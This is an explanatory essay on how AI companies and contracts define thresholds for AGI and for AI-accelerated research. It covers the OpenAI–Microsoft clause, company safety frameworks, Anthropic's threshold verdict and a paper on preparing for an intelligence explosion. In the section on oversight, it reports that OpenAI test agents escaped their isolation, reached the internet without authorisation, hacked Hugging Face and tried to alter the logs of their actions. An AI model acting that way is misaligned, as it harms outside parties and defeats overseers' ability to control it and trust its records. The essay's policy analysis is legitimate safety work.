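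The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter is too loose to settle a dispute between OpenAI and Microsoft. Their 2023 agreement reportedly used a financial test instead, under which AGI would arrive only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Accountants can check profits, but profits are a poor measure of intelligence. A company could earn that much from many narrow products, or build an AGI and earn little because its competitors sold something similar for less. The test also depended on the *ability* to generate profits, so applying it might still have required a forecast.

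In October 2025 the companies changed who would decide. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent expert panel would now have to verify the declaration. As OpenAI (2025) explained in its announcement, several terms depended on AGI:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
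- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would last until AGI, although it would keep a licence to models and products through 2032, even those built after AGI.

The announcement didn't name the panel's members or give the definition they would apply. The definition could easily have decided the outcome, since GPT-6 Astra counts as AGI under some definitions and not others. If OpenAI had revenue of $50 billion a year and owed Microsoft a fifth of it, a verdict one year earlier would have saved OpenAI $10 billion. OpenAI therefore had a reason to want an early verdict, while Microsoft had a reason to want it delayed.

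No panel ever had to rule on a declaration of AGI. In February 2026 the companies said their contractual definition of AGI had not changed, but two months later they amended the agreement again. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April, its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead, and Brockman's remark in September that AGI was no longer a trigger in the contract supports this. The payments to Microsoft did not change when OpenAI's executives talked of an "AGI era" that month.

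OpenAI said the amendment was meant to provide flexibility and predictability. It didn't say that AGI had proved too hard to define, but the companies replaced the AGI threshold with dates and a spending cap, which neither side can dispute.

### The companies' thresholds for self-improvement

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out how the company intends to manage the risks of its most powerful models. Anthropic clarified its threshold for AI research in April 2026, after readers pointed out unclear wording, and the current version took effect on 8 July. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains the two ways to reach the threshold. One is a single model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which is close to full automation of AI research. The other is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, which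 has to meet these conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as the baseline pace would bring in two.
- The new pace is double what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and also double the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or chips.
- If the trend continued, it would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

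The choice of baseline can change whether the threshold is met. Suppose that before AI gave much help, a company's models gained 14 points on some index in an average year and 18 in the best year. If they now gain 30, the pace is 2.1 times the average but only 1.7 times the best. METR's baseline included a slow stretch, so its estimate of roughly 2 doesn't necessarily meet Anthropic's stricter condition.

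OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. "Critical" means full automation of AI research. OpenAI would consider it reached if it had a superhuman research agent, or if a generation of model improvement took a fifth as long as in 2024 for several months. OpenAI's example is a cut to four weeks, which implies that a generation took 20 weeks in 2024. If confirming the speedup took three months, the company would by then have made about 60 weeks of progress at the 2024 rate.

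Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its February 2025 version, also has two levels. AI reaches the lower level if it substantially accelerates AI progress, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. It reaches the higher level if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost.

| Trigger | Quantity | Baseline | Who judges | What follows |
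| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI–Microsoft contract, October 2025 | AGI, by a definition in the contract | None published | OpenAI declares it and an expert panel verifies it | Revenue sharing and some of Microsoft's rights end |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Pace of AI progress, doubled | Pace without much help from AI | Anthropic, with outside review of its risk reports | More monitoring, security and alignment work |
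| OpenAI's "Critical" level, 2025 | Time per generation of models, cut to a fifth | 2024 | OpenAI | Development halts until OpenAI has set out adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind's lower level, 2025 | Pace of AI progress, for example doubled | 2020–2024 | Google DeepMind | A response plan, including better protection against theft of the model |

Progress per year is easier to measure than general intelligence, but these thresholds need an arbitrary pass mark, just as definitions of AGI do. A laboratory could also meet a condition on speed even if its feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself. Anthropic's last condition, that the trend would probably lead to greater acceleration, comes closest to testing for self-sustaining acceleration, but it depends on a forecast.

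### Anthropic's change of verdict

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from its models automating research as very low. METR agreed but considered the evidence inadequate. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it.

The next report, in August, did address acceleration. It rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently than before. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that this was because models had reached the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests. The report put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in the private version that its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that a true figure above 2 was still plausible.

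METR's figure of 1.97, from the same private version, is just short of 2. The gap equals about eleven days of progress a year at the old pace, which is far less than anyone can measure. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. In early November, Cotra concluded from METR's later assessment that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then.

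Anthropic's own position changed within about two weeks. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe its risks to investors, and Zinner compares the successive versions:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it added that it had missed one in this way before, and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold.
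- On 9 November, its technical report on a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, stated that Anthropic didn't consider this model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain.
- On 10 November, it told investors that it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

The last two statements are compatible because the threshold also covers a doubling that the company expects but has not yet observed. This makes sense because an acceleration appears in test scores only after the research behind it has taken place. If progress has doubled in speed and the company waits a year to be sure, it will have made what used to be two years' worth of progress before taking any precautions.

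But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. Anthropic didn't tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. According to Zinner, METR says Anthropic's redactions prevented it from sharing some evidence, including forecasts for future models. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them. Anthropic's worry about helping its competitors is reasonable and will become more important as the race gets closer.

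It's also hard to infer anything from Anthropic's motives. Faster research might impress investors, but a company selling shares also has a legal reason to disclose risks early. The AGI clause at least involved two companies with opposite interests, and each could have challenged the other. Under a safety policy, the company that has to take the precautions also decides when they apply. METR can disagree in public, but only Anthropic can make the determination. Still, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026* credits the company with revealing a lot of information it did not have to disclose.

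Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold. Under its policy, the company plans to record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans security research, systematic checks of its models' alignment, and better internal testing of its safeguards. These plans would let it monitor and protect its research as the work continues. The policy also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

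Yang (2026) reports in *Anthropic may soon reach the threshold for AI significantly accelerating R&D*, an article for the Chinese news site DoNews, that Anthropic has no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that becomes technically possible. The company was considering a policy change to preserve human control, which may add a further restriction.

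### The case for acting before full automation

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues want governments to start preparing now for an intelligence explosion, which they define as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The paper's 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

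One of their reasons for urgency is how quickly progress could accelerate. Using Ho and Whitfill's estimates of the return to research, they calculate that progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks, and a law that took two years to pass would come too late. The calculation assumes that the returns stay high and that no other bottleneck appears, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed. But even a much smaller speed-up would happen faster than most legislation could pass, so there would still be reason to prepare early.

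Governments may also fail to notice the change, because companies use their newest systems internally first. Anthropic reported that AI completed 1 per cent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26 per cent in August. A regulator who received one report a year could have missed the entire rise.

Human oversight could also weaken well before AI can do all of a laboratory's research. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the expertise to fix them. Chan and colleagues cite an incident that did not require such capable AI. OpenAI tested the hacking ability of about 1,200 internal agents, which were supposed to work in isolation from one another. The agents set up a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and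 tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

Some defences can't be sped up much either. AI might help design viruses and vaccines equally quickly, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time.

The paper's first recommendation is that governments consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does, how quickly their algorithms improve, and how they divide spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers. These figures would help economists estimate the returns to research and detect the start of an acceleration. Outside auditors could also work inside the companies, much as government inspectors work at nuclear power stations. These transparency measures are the strongest of the proposals, because the data would be useful whichever side is right. If returns are falling steeply, the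 reports would show that an explosion is less likely.

Chan and colleagues also recommend developing ways to constrain an explosion. Governments could make further development conditional on good monitoring, limit how much AI capabilities may rise within a given period, or prepare to pause particular research jobs in data centres. They could also develop ways to check that rival countries are keeping to an agreement. A limit on capability gains would need an agreed scale, so companies and regulators could dispute the boundary as METR and Anthropic did. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could use badly designed rules to slow every company except its favourite. They suggest applying the strictest reporting and auditing rules to companies at the frontier of AI research ability or above some threshold, but don't propose a figure.

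The remaining recommendation is to prepare society for the effects. Governments could write emergency plans for mass unemployment or a loss of control over AI, fund medical defences against engineered diseases, and make sure courts, legislatures and citizens have their own AI tools to check how the executive uses AI. Chan and colleagues want many of these preparations to begin immediately because the safeguards can take years to build. Governments can start without first agreeing whether any company has crossed a threshold.
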